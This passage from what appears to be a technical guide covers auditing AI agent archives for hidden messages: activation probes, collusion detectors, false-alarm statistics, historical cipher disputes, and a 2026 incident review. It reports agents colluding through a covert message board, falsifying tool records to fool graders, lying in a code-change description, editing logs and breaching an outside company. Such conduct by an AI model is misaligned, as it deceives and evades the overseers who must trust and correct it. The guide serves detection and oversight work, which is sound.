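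In the later middle layers, the logit lens often showed the English word that the model was about to write in cipher. It worked best at around layer 58. To reconstruct a whole chain of thought, the researchers took the top word at each position and dropped repeats. A small language model then turned these words into readable English, and a larger model compared the result with the true text. Layer 58 gave much better reconstructions than layer 40, and keeping only high-confidence words improved them further.

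The reconstruction does not use the cipher, but the researchers picked layer 58 by checking its output against the correct translation. An auditor without a translation could try every layer and see which ones produce coherent English.

Rot13 is also an easy case. Anyone can decode it from the text alone, and each ciphered word corresponds to one English word. Fang and Marks made their training data by converting the original model's English reasoning, and their fine-tuning changed the model only slightly. They point out that this may have preserved English in the middle layers. A code that developed during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word for word. They also did not test steganographic reasoning, where the lens might return words from the cover text.

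### Describing activations in sentences

Newer tools produce sentences instead of single words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether the model knows that it is being evaluated. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt version ĥ is close to the original h. The researchers measured success as

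1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A method that produces descriptions of a model's activations was used in safety checks of Anthropic's models. In one training transcript, the company had told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a piece of code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead that grader, but the model had written nothing about this. Someone with only the transcript could see that the line was false but might take it for a mistake.

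Because training rewarded the two models only for rebuilding the activations accurately, they could have developed a hidden code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The second model still rebuilt the activations almost as well, so there was little sign of a code.

Two other groups tested similar tools on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers 12 such models. The tools' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the tools had been built for the original models, before fine-tuning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described the difference between the activations of the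 fine-tuned and original models, and recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

But these models were writing hints, so a good reader might have guessed the word from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty in evaluating such tools, because a tool may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. An auditor already has the text, so the tool is useful only if it finds something that a capable reader of the transcript would not. A simple control is to ask the same question of a model that sees only the transcript.

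The descriptions also contain many false statements. One wrongly claimed that a passage about Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. But they could check only statements about the text, not statements about what the model was thinking. Descriptions can also differ between tools. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an activation oracle's and a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the same activation shared only a minority of concepts.

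Compute is another problem for a large archive. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every position in a million-token agent trace would take 500 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

An auditor who samples only some positions in a text could easily miss a hidden message of a few words. In one safety test, researchers described the model's internal activity at 50 random positions in each response to see whether the model suspected a test. They found fewer signs of suspicion in these descriptions than in the model's own writing, apparently because the relevant passages were short. Even the descriptions of tokens next to those passages did not mention suspicion.

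### Agents that work together in secret

When agents exchange hidden messages, an auditor can examine the activations of both sender and receiver. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with blackjack. One agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner in ordinary table talk, while two others played honestly. The pair invented a new code for each of 20 games, and another 20 games had no collusion.

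The researchers trained their probes on committee discussions rather than blackjack games. In these discussions, some agents had secretly agreed to push for a particular vote. The researchers tried five ways of combining information from all the agents into one group score. On each of four open models, the best of these had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples from the committee data, caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs.

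On one model, one method separated the two sets of games perfectly. But there were only 20 innocent games, so its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 14%. The probes did worse on other tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, where the best method caught 38% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. In a separate experiment where nobody had told the agents to collude, three of the five methods did no better than chance.

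In the blackjack and committee tests, every colluding agent had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so the probes might have detected the instruction instead of the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman checked this by adding agents that refused the same instruction. A probe built like the one from Rose and colleagues could not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46).

They then trained two better probes, one to separate colluders from honest agents and refusers, and the other on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to collude. The table shows each probe's AUROC.

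| Agents compared | Probe trained on colluders and refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join or refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The second row resembles an archive that has lost the agents' private instructions. A live probe can detect an instruction hidden from the monitor because it reads the activations while the instruction is still in the model's context. An auditor has to recompute the activations from the log, so they will reflect the instruction only if the log includes it, in which case the auditor can read it directly. The probe trained on free choices does respond to the decision itself, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 45% of attempts in the committee task.

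Recomputed activations are more useful when the goal is in the model's weights. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, and its prompts did not mention collusion. Their first probe distinguished this model's messages from those of a model fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC was still 0.991 for messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the group's preferred option. However, the probe may have detected some other trace of the training replies, such as their style.

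Applying a probe to a new task or model causes further problems. When Mohsin and Rahman applied a probe from the committee task to code reviews, it still ranked the cases well, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%. A probe from the code reviews produced 4.0% on the committee task. An auditor can correct the false alarm rate with honest examples of the new task. Adapting to a different model is harder because its activations are arranged differently. Rose and colleagues trained separate probes for each of their four models. An archive written by many models would therefore need labelled examples for each one.

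A probe may also respond to a text's subject or form. Mohsin and Rahman cite earlier work in which probes for lying also flagged honest text about deception. In their own data, four simple features, including message length and the agent's place in the speaking order, separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88. An auditor can guard against this by including innocent texts on the same subject and comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only such features.

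### Testing whether the model used the information

A successful probe or a convincing description shows at most that some information was present in the activations. To find out whether the model used it, researchers change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a task in which a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited a description of its activations to replace "reward" with "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and depended partly on small numerical details of how the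 model ran. In another experiment, a similar edit changed the planned rhyme in a poem only about half the time.

When Mohsin and Rahman removed the pattern that their probe relied on from the colluders' activations, the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. Removing a random pattern had no such effect. But adding the probe's pattern to agents that had refused did not make them collude. The model seems to use this pattern when it colludes, but the pattern is not enough to cause collusion.

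An auditor could run a similar test on an old transcript. Suppose the activations after a paragraph about gardening seem to hold the running total of an unrelated sum. The auditor could change that total from 7 to 8 in the activations and let the model continue. If its later results changed to match, and random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, there would be a much stronger case that the activations held the total. The auditor would still need to show that the paragraph's text encoded the total, since the model might have computed it internally from the prompt.

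In May 2026 AISI assessed these methods in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts. In a summary, Taylor calls methods that examine a model's internals a "promising backstop", but not yet mature enough to compensate if other kinds of oversight weaken. Some developers had begun to use linear probes in their products, while the more advanced methods were still experimental audit tools.

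Taylor adds that undesired behaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about natural-language descriptions of activations, which may leave out information that a model cannot put into words. A model fine-tuned to leak secrets might be an example. Descriptions of its activations might never mention the leak, even if a probe could find it.

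## How can a real message be told from a chance pattern?

Every detector flags some text with no hidden message, and in a large archive these false alarms can outnumber the real messages by thousands to one. An auditor who tries enough ways of reading the texts will also find words, and even sentences, that nobody put there. Cryptologists and statisticians have faced both problems, often in disputes over supposed codes in old books, and their tests apply to AI transcripts too.

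### Why most flags are false

Suppose an archive contains 10 million transcripts, and 10 of them have a hidden message. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of the messages and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 9 or 10 of the transcripts that have a message and about 100,000 that don't, so the chance that a flagged transcript has a message is about 1 in 10,000.

Provos and Honeyman (2003), in *Hide and Seek*, give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

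share of flags that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of texts with a message, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When messages are rare, f matters far more than d. In the example, perfect detection would add at most one real message, while a lower false-positive rate would greatly change the result.

| False-positive rate | Innocent transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
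|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 49% |

For half the flags to be real, the false-positive rate must be close to one in a million. An auditor would need about 3 million clean texts to show that a detector is this good, because a detector that raises no false alarms on n clean texts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence).

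A second test that also has a false-positive rate of 1% will cut the 100,000 false alarms to 1,000 if its errors are independent of the first test's. But two statistical detectors may both flag a text because of the same unusual subject or style, in which case the second removes far fewer false alarms. A different kind of test, such as trying to extract the message, is a better follow-up.

### Two million images from eBay

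In 2001, American newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in images on the internet, including on auction sites. To check, Provos and Honeyman downloaded more than two million images from eBay auctions (*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, 2001). Their detector looked for the statistical traces of three free programs, JSteg, JPHide and OutGuess. It flagged about 17,000 images, a little under 1%, and about 15,000 of those flags were for JPHide.

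The researchers thought most of the flags were false. The detector had raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from a digital camera, but many images on the internet were of much lower quality.

They then tried to extract the messages by guessing passwords from a dictionary of about 850,000 words, using some 60 computers. JPHide stores at least 40 bits that a guess has to match, so a wrong password should pass only about once in a trillion tries. Testing every word on all 15,000 images takes about 13 billion guesses. The chance that even one wrong password would pass is therefore about 1%, so a match would have been convincing.

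OutGuess stores almost nothing that can confirm a password, so a large dictionary produced plausible passwords for every image. A match would therefore have been very weak evidence of a hidden message, and the researchers could not use this search to tell whether the flagged images contained one.

They found no hidden messages. They had added images with known passwords to every batch to check that the search worked, and it found those passwords. They later examined a million images from Usenet, an older system of discussion groups. According to LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography*, the detector flagged about 20,000 of them. The researchers ran a dictionary attack with 1.8 million words and phrases on the images flagged for JSteg and JPHide, and again found no hidden messages.

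The search found no JPHide messages on eBay, so there were probably very few, unless the senders chose unusually good passwords. In tests, the detector missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide messages. The researchers cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were easy to guess. If people hiding messages chose passwords that were just as easy to guess, the search would have found about 10% of JPHide messages even at the worst miss rate. If there had been 30 on eBay, it would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

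The search was weak evidence about anything else, because it could not detect the latest version of OutGuess and missed nearly all JSteg messages shorter than 50 bytes. In 2001 Provos and Honeyman thought the most likely explanation was that nobody was using steganography significantly on the internet. By 2003 they also acknowledged that they might have been looking in the wrong place. *StegoAppDB* (2019) still reports no known study of how many people use steganography.

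### Words that nobody wrote

The eBay search looked for three known programs. An auditor who doesn't know the hiding scheme has to try many patterns, and some will appear by chance.

The gardening answer at the start of this reference spelled TEST with the first letters of four sentences. Suppose each of those letters begins one sentence in fifteen. The probability that four sentences in a row spell TEST is then (1/15)⁴, or 1 in 50,625. If 10 million transcripts average 20 sentences each, the word could start in about 200 million places, so it should appear about 4,000 times by chance.

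Ten real messages would not be detectable from that total, since chance alone makes it vary by about √4,000, or 63. The average expected by chance also depends on how often each letter begins a sentence. The auditor can estimate this average by shuffling the sentences within each transcript and counting again, which keeps the same first letters but breaks up any message in their order.

Comparing the text with similar texts is another simple check. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, discusses a scholar who believed that Shakespeare had hidden the name of the Earl of Southampton, Wriothesley, in his sonnets. Three lines contain every letter of the name twice, but Shapiro calculates that chance would produce about three such lines in the sonnets' more than 2,100. The scholar had checked sonnets by other poets and found the same rate, but he kept to his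 theory.

Each extra word or reading rule an auditor tests raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 1,000 words, each at a false-positive rate of 1%, should expect about 10 false alarms. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, the auditor must use a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for each of the 1,000 tests. The correction works even if the tests overlap, but it makes weak signals harder to detect. The number of tests must also include the ideas the auditor tried and dropped.

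When nobody can count the tests, the auditor can use held-out data, which are texts left out of the search. The auditor explores one half of the archive freely, writes down the most promising rule, and tries it once on the other half. If the rule was a coincidence, it should do no better there than chance. Related transcripts must stay in the same half, because otherwise an accidental acrostic in a copied answer could appear in both. This method can't confirm a message that a sender used only once.

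### A code in Genesis, and in *War and Peace*

The "Bible code" shows how a result can pass a formal correction and a test on new data and still be wrong. In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published an experiment on the Hebrew text of Genesis. They looked for words spelled by evenly spaced letters, such as every fiftieth letter. Any long text contains many such words. They claimed that the names of famous rabbis, who lived long after Genesis was written, appeared unusually close to the rabbis' dates of birth or death.

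"Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis" (1994) tested whether the names of rabbis and their dates of birth or death, spelled out by evenly spaced letters, appear unusually close together in Genesis. It compared the true pairs of names and dates with random pairings. Because it used four measures of closeness, it multiplied the smallest p-value by four, a Bonferroni correction. After the correction, the probability of a result at least this strong arising by chance was about 1 in 60,000. The test used a second list of rabbis, drawn up after a statistician asked for a fresh sample.

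*Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) traced the result mainly to the choice of names. A medieval rabbi may be known by several spellings, titles, nicknames and acronyms, and the experiment used fewer than half of those available. To show how much the choice mattered, two of the researchers made a new list for the same 32 rabbis. They kept 83 of the names, dropped 20 and added 29, and justified each change by the standards of the original. The new list gave a result of one in a million in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, but nothing of interest in Genesis.

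The original result was also fragile. Without the four most influential rabbis, it weakened from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. The experiment used three of at least eight ways to write a date. Of the 255 possible combinations of those eight, the one it used gave the best result on two of the four measures that McKay and colleagues examined. They tried many other small changes to the method, and most weakened the result. They took this as strong evidence that someone had tuned the data to the test, perhaps indirectly, but did not speculate about how.

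Their most direct evidence came from repeating the experiment. A historian who had not seen the original names compiled his own for the same rabbis, and even on the best of the four measures, 23% of random pairings did as well as the true one. For a different group of rabbis, 40% did. In a third experiment, he followed the conventions of the original researchers' first list, and the figure was 25%. He revised that list after the team pointed out some differences in style, and the result was a still unremarkable 6.6% with the Bonferroni correction.

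The second list of rabbis was new, but its names could still have been chosen to fit the test. An auditor can make the same mistake with held-out transcripts by deciding, after seeing them, that "exam" counts as "test" or that a heading doesn't count as a sentence. Using a language model to search for codes increases this risk, since it can try thousands of readings and report only the best one. The auditor should keep a record of every reading the model tried.

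### The Friedmans' rules

In the 1950s the American cryptologists William and Elizebeth Friedman examined similar claims. Many people believed that Shakespeare's plays contained ciphers revealing their true author, usually Francis Bacon. According to Time magazine's *Scrambled Ciphers & Bacon*, William had led the team that broke Japan's "purple" cipher shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The couple published their findings in 1957 as *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined*.

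The Friedmans asked whether each method could produce only the message its inventor claimed to have found, rather than arguing about who wrote the plays. Time reports that William Friedman applied one author's "Masonic Code" to a play and extracted a message that began by naming Theodore Roosevelt as the play's true author. A method that can produce this message as easily as one about Bacon is not evidence for either.

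*A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* summarises the Friedmans' conditions. The decoded text must be grammatical and make sense, though it need not be true. The key must be unambiguous, and anyone who knows the rules must be able to apply them without exceptions. Two people working separately should then get the same message.

The page applies these conditions to a book printed in 1499, the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*. The decorated capitals that open its chapters, read in order, spell a 38-letter Latin sentence meaning that Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia. The reader doesn't choose, skip or rearrange any letters, and it is hard to believe that 38 consecutive letters formed a grammatical sentence by chance.

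### How long must a decoded message be?

A good solution can still involve some choices, as when a codebreaker has to find the right key. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) shows how to calculate how much text is needed to make up for them. The *unicity distance* is the approximate length at which only one solution remains:

unicity distance = H / D

H is the entropy of the key, which is log₂ of the number of possible keys if all are equally likely. D is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. A letter chosen uniformly at random carries about 4.7 bits, but a letter in English text carries much less because English is partly predictable. *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) puts the difference, D, at about 3.2 bits per letter.

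The formula comes from counting false solutions. There are 2ᴴ keys, and a random string of N letters has a chance of about 1 in 2ᴰᴺ of reading as English. The expected number of keys that give readable text by accident is therefore about

2^(H − D × N)

which falls to 1 when N = H/D.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys, so H is about 88.4 bits, and Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* gives a unicity distance of 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon's estimates were 27 and 30, which agreed with experience. He noted that it was usually easy to find several solutions for a cipher of 20 letters, while a cipher of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution.

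Shannon considered a solution trustworthy if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if it is about the same length or shorter. Shapiro suggests requiring a text perhaps 50% longer than the unicity distance, partly because estimates of redundancy are uncertain. For simple substitution, that would be about 42 letters.

Shapiro's main advice is to count every free choice as part of the key. A French dialogue on love from the late sixteenth century was published under a false name, but the first letters of a 14-line poem at the front spell THOMAS SEBILLET. If there were five such poems, and the name could have been in either the first or the last letters of the lines, there are 10 possible keys. H is then 3.3 bits, and the unicity distance is about one letter. If the reader could instead choose any of the first ten letters in each line, there would be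 10¹⁴ keys and a unicity distance of about 15 letters. The name has only 14 letters, so finding it would prove nothing.

Auditors can treat an archive search the same way, because where a message starts is also a free choice. With 200 million possible starting places, H is about 28 bits, so chance should produce a readable acrostic of about nine letters somewhere in the archive. Trying 100 reading rules adds about two letters to that length. These figures are rough, since the formula is less reliable for short texts and sentences begin with some letters much more often than others. But they suggest that a hidden eight-letter name is weak evidence, while a hidden 40-letter sentence would be hard to explain as luck.

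The size of the search matters even for very simple ciphers. Someone wrote eight letters in cipher in the margin of an early copy of Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*. Moving each letter 12 places along the alphabet gives "Lo: Lester", which probably means the Earl of Leicester. There are only 24 possible shifts, and Shapiro puts the chance of an accidental solution at 1 in 458,000. That is convincing for a single note, but an auditor who tried every shift on 10 million eight-letter strings should expect about 22 accidental solutions.

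A decoder that repairs mistakes has even more freedom. Shapiro cites an analysis of a Zodiac Killer cipher in which spelling errors and poor grammar in the solution meant that the text had to be longer before the solution could be trusted. Language models make such repairs without being asked, as Gemini did in the tests by Tailor and colleagues. An auditor should therefore apply the rule with an ordinary program and show the raw output, including the errors.

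A glossary of odd words, such as those in o3's reasoning, raises the same difficulty. If the auditor can give each word any meaning, every new word adds to the key, and a word that appears only once can fit almost any interpretation. The evidence for a meaning comes from later passages where it still makes sense.

### A practical standard of proof

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has been hiding warnings in its gardening advice. The auditor should first write down an exact rule, such as "take the first letters of the first four sentences of each answer", and the words that will count as a message. The rule should also cover awkward cases such as headings and lists. Checking only the start of each answer reduces the number of times TEST is expected to appear by chance in 10 million transcripts from about 4,000 to about 200.

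The rule then has to work on new text. In 50,000 answers that the auditor has not yet examined, chance would produce TEST about once. Thirty cases would be very hard to attribute to chance, unless they were copies of the same advice. If the suspected message occurs only once, the auditor has to rely on its length, which should be well beyond the unicity distance.

A real message should also have a plausible reader, meaning a person or model that received the text, could have known the rule and had some use for the message. An answer seen by one user and no other model is a poor way to warn other models. The message must also be able to survive changes to the text before it reaches the reader. This is another weakness of the Bible code. McKay and colleagues found that deleting 50 letters at random was enough to remove the effect, and they think copyists changed Genesis far more than that over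 the centuries.

Finally, changing the message should change what the reader does. If the suspected reader is still available, the auditor can replace "Trim the lowest shoots" with "Remove the lowest shoots", so that the first letters no longer spell TEST. As a control, the auditor can change "lowest" to "bottom", which keeps the hidden word intact. Suppose a model behaves more cautiously on its next task after reading the original advice. If the first edit removes that effect over many trials and the second does not, the model is probably responding to the hidden word. If the reader has been retired, the first three tests may still show that the text contains a message, but the auditor will have no direct evidence that it influenced any reader.

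## How is an archive of AI logs audited, and what must it contain?

The fullest public example of an AI log audit is the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August working through the roughly 1,300 agent traces and 70,000 messages described at the start. They were studying the agents' behavior rather than searching for steganography, but an auditor looking for hidden messages would face the same problems with missing data, falsified records and unreliable search tools.

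### How complete was the data?

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board, and asked for more. OpenAI then supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the final day, a full copy of the board. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face.

On a second visit, the researchers tested how much of the relevant activity this selection had caught. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 that concerned the attack, and looked in the selection for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the writers. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and found the writers of 25%. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%, so the keyword search had missed most of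 the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It supplied all 1,196 transcripts of evaluation runs between July 7 and July 13 that contained the board's address. The researchers drew another 100 messages. This time their tools found the exact action that posted each of 93 messages and the probable writer of six more. If the sample was representative, agents whose transcripts were not supplied could still have written up to about 5% of the messages.

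The researchers learned only on the third visit, from the fuller data, that agents had falsified some of their tool records. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

The transcripts covered nearly every agent but omitted some of what the agents did. The virtual machines they worked on sometimes reset to an earlier state, and the researchers estimate that this erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. One agent found messages that it had evidently written but had no memory of sending. Other transcripts ended before the agent stopped working, in at least one case by about two hours.

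OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30, and the rest appear as paraphrases. It also removed some figures, including details of the resets. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions. But outsiders can't check a chain of thought for anything hidden in its wording when they have only a paraphrase.

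### Were the messages disguised?

The agents wrote to one another in abbreviated English. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", in which an agent stuck on its task asked for ideas. The letters "zz" placed a message at the top of the listing that other agents saw. Agents also discussed the board openly in their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people.

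In July the agents put the messages in the names of folders in a store of software packages, an unexpected place for a conversation. At least 28 of the files on the board were encrypted but still recognisable as files.

Agents sometimes disguised their actions from outsiders. One proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". The description was a lie, but it contained no hidden message for another reader to decode.

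The coordination the researchers found was readable, but they would probably have missed a well-disguised message. The part of the package store that held the board had about 20 million entries, and they worked directly only with the 1.2 million that began with "zz". With an OpenAI researcher's help, they checked the rest, partly through a random sample, and saw nothing that looked like intentional communication. A message designed to look like an ordinary entry would have passed that check. OpenAI selected the final set of transcripts by the board's address, so an agent that used only another channel would also have been missing from it.

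### Why did nobody stop it?

Anyone who read the board could have seen that something was wrong. Staff recognised the board on June 27 but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents' activity then overloaded the package store, which failed on July 4. OpenAI treated this as a security breach and rebuilt the store, which also cleared the board. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

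OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company already had models monitoring the chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but had not turned them on for these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate may be too optimistic about the next incident, because OpenAI used this one to improve its monitors' detection of the same kinds of behaviour. A fairer test would use behaviour that the monitor's developers had not seen. A faster alert would also have achieved little if the person who received it had again let the run continue.

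For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An archive audit needs a similar rule, agreed before the search starts, about who receives the findings and who can act on them.

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the blog post that they "should have".

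### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13 and to seven agreed questions. These limits excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. Nearly all the material came from July 7 or later. The researchers could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

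Critics objected that three people with a few days and a narrow brief could not investigate an incident of this size. Some argued that the report was not independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite the researchers back if it disliked the result. Others replied that OpenAI had extended the visit twice and supplied much more data when the first set was inadequate.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They took no payment from OpenAI, although they accepted free computing credits. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and consider the investigation an excellent precedent.

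The completeness tests led to a far better set of transcripts, which supports the defenders on one point. The objection about scope remains, because an auditor can be confident of having nearly all the messages from one board in one week and still know little about the months before it.

Another gap is that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions in general terms. That may be enough for most readers, but an auditor looking for a key to hidden messages would want the exact wording, because the instructions could include a rule for hiding them.

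### Check the records first

An audit should begin by checking that the records are accurate, because every later test assumes that they are. The auditor makes a copy that nobody can change, then compares the transcripts with logs from systems that the agents did not control. If a file server recorded 1,000 uploads and the transcripts account for 930, the auditor needs to explain the other 70 before relying on any search of the text.

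This step is particularly important because tool records can be falsified. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts. The agents' stated aim in these small tests was to fool an automated grader. More extensive falsification might have been harder to see.

OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or different attempts, but neither account explains the discrepancy. The METR and Redwood researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. A separate record of the commands each machine actually ran could settle the question.

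Where an agent's log is stored also matters. Many agents edited or deleted log files they could reach on their own machines, but this didn't affect the investigation because a different system had recorded the transcripts. The message board was less secure. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but they could not rule it out.

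The auditor may also be able to reconstruct missing times. In this case, tool outputs seen by the agents often included the current time, and the researchers used those times to estimate when the actions in between happened. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. One was wrong by about nine hours because there were few known times near it.

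Such errors matter when an auditor tries to show that one agent acted on another's message. An error of nine hours could make the reply appear to come before the message. The auditor should therefore report the likely error for each reconstructed time, not just the average for the whole archive.

### Prepare, search and sort the text

The next step is to normalise a working copy, as described earlier for invisible characters, and decode anything in a standard format. For example, OpenAI found agents leaving notes for one another during training in web addresses, where codes such as "%3A" replace punctuation. A search for the original phrase would miss the encoded version. On the message board, Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files among more than a million fragments and decoded 4,489 of them. The other 1,366 were incomplete or damaged.

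Language models can then search for suspicious behaviour. Wijk and colleagues ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as falsifying records or communicating outside the main board. They divided each transcript into sections short enough for a model to read. For every section, the model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other models read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then wrote summaries for the researchers.

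To find hidden messages, the auditor would also search for particular schemes and for a written key. Any instruction about how to format an answer, or any unexplained agreement between agents, deserves a closer look.

Clustering, or grouping similar passages, helps an auditor find patterns nobody thought to search for. Wijk and colleagues had a model sort messages into 56 kinds of work. The model often confused attempts to fool the grader with attempts to tamper with transcripts, so they merged those groups. They also found that messages made little sense alone, so a useful entry had to include what the writer was doing when it sent the message and what each reader did next.

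This information could also help auditors find disguised messages. The researchers rated each message by how much it changed its reader's behaviour. An auditor could do the same for every text that one agent reads from another, then look for texts that had a large effect for no visible reason. If an agent abandons its task immediately after reading a routine status update, the update may have contained a hidden message, though the agent could also have stopped for an unrelated reason.

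Simple counts can help an auditor decide where to look first. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An auditor with limited time should include many long runs and failed tasks, along with some ordinary ones for comparison.

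Statistical tests come next, and their results depend heavily on what the auditor counts. In a review of one training run, OpenAI found that agents communicated with each other without authorisation at a fairly constant rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A test that counted every case equally would have missed the increase.

### How often are the search tools wrong?

Several tools now use language models to search transcripts. Docent, from the research group Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with AISI's Inspect software, let a user describe the behaviour to look for in plain language. Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations, groups them by topic and shows analysts the groups instead of individual chats. In a 2024 test on artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. But recognising a conversation's topic is much easier than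 noticing a deliberately hidden message.

Wijk and colleagues give some of the best evidence on how such tools perform on real agent traces. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the work.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Trace 100 random messages to the agent that wrote them | Exact action found for 93, writer only for 6 |
| Find agents that considered alerting a person | 10 flagged, of which 3 to 6 were correct |
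| Find transcripts with falsified tool records | 96 found, but several known cases missed |
| Find agents interested in tampering with their transcripts | About 20% with a strict definition, about 50% with looser ones |

The search for agents that considered alerting someone wrongly flagged at most seven of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 0.5%. Because the behaviour was so rare, those errors still made up between 40% and 70% of all flags. The same arithmetic, described in the previous section, applies to searches for hidden messages.

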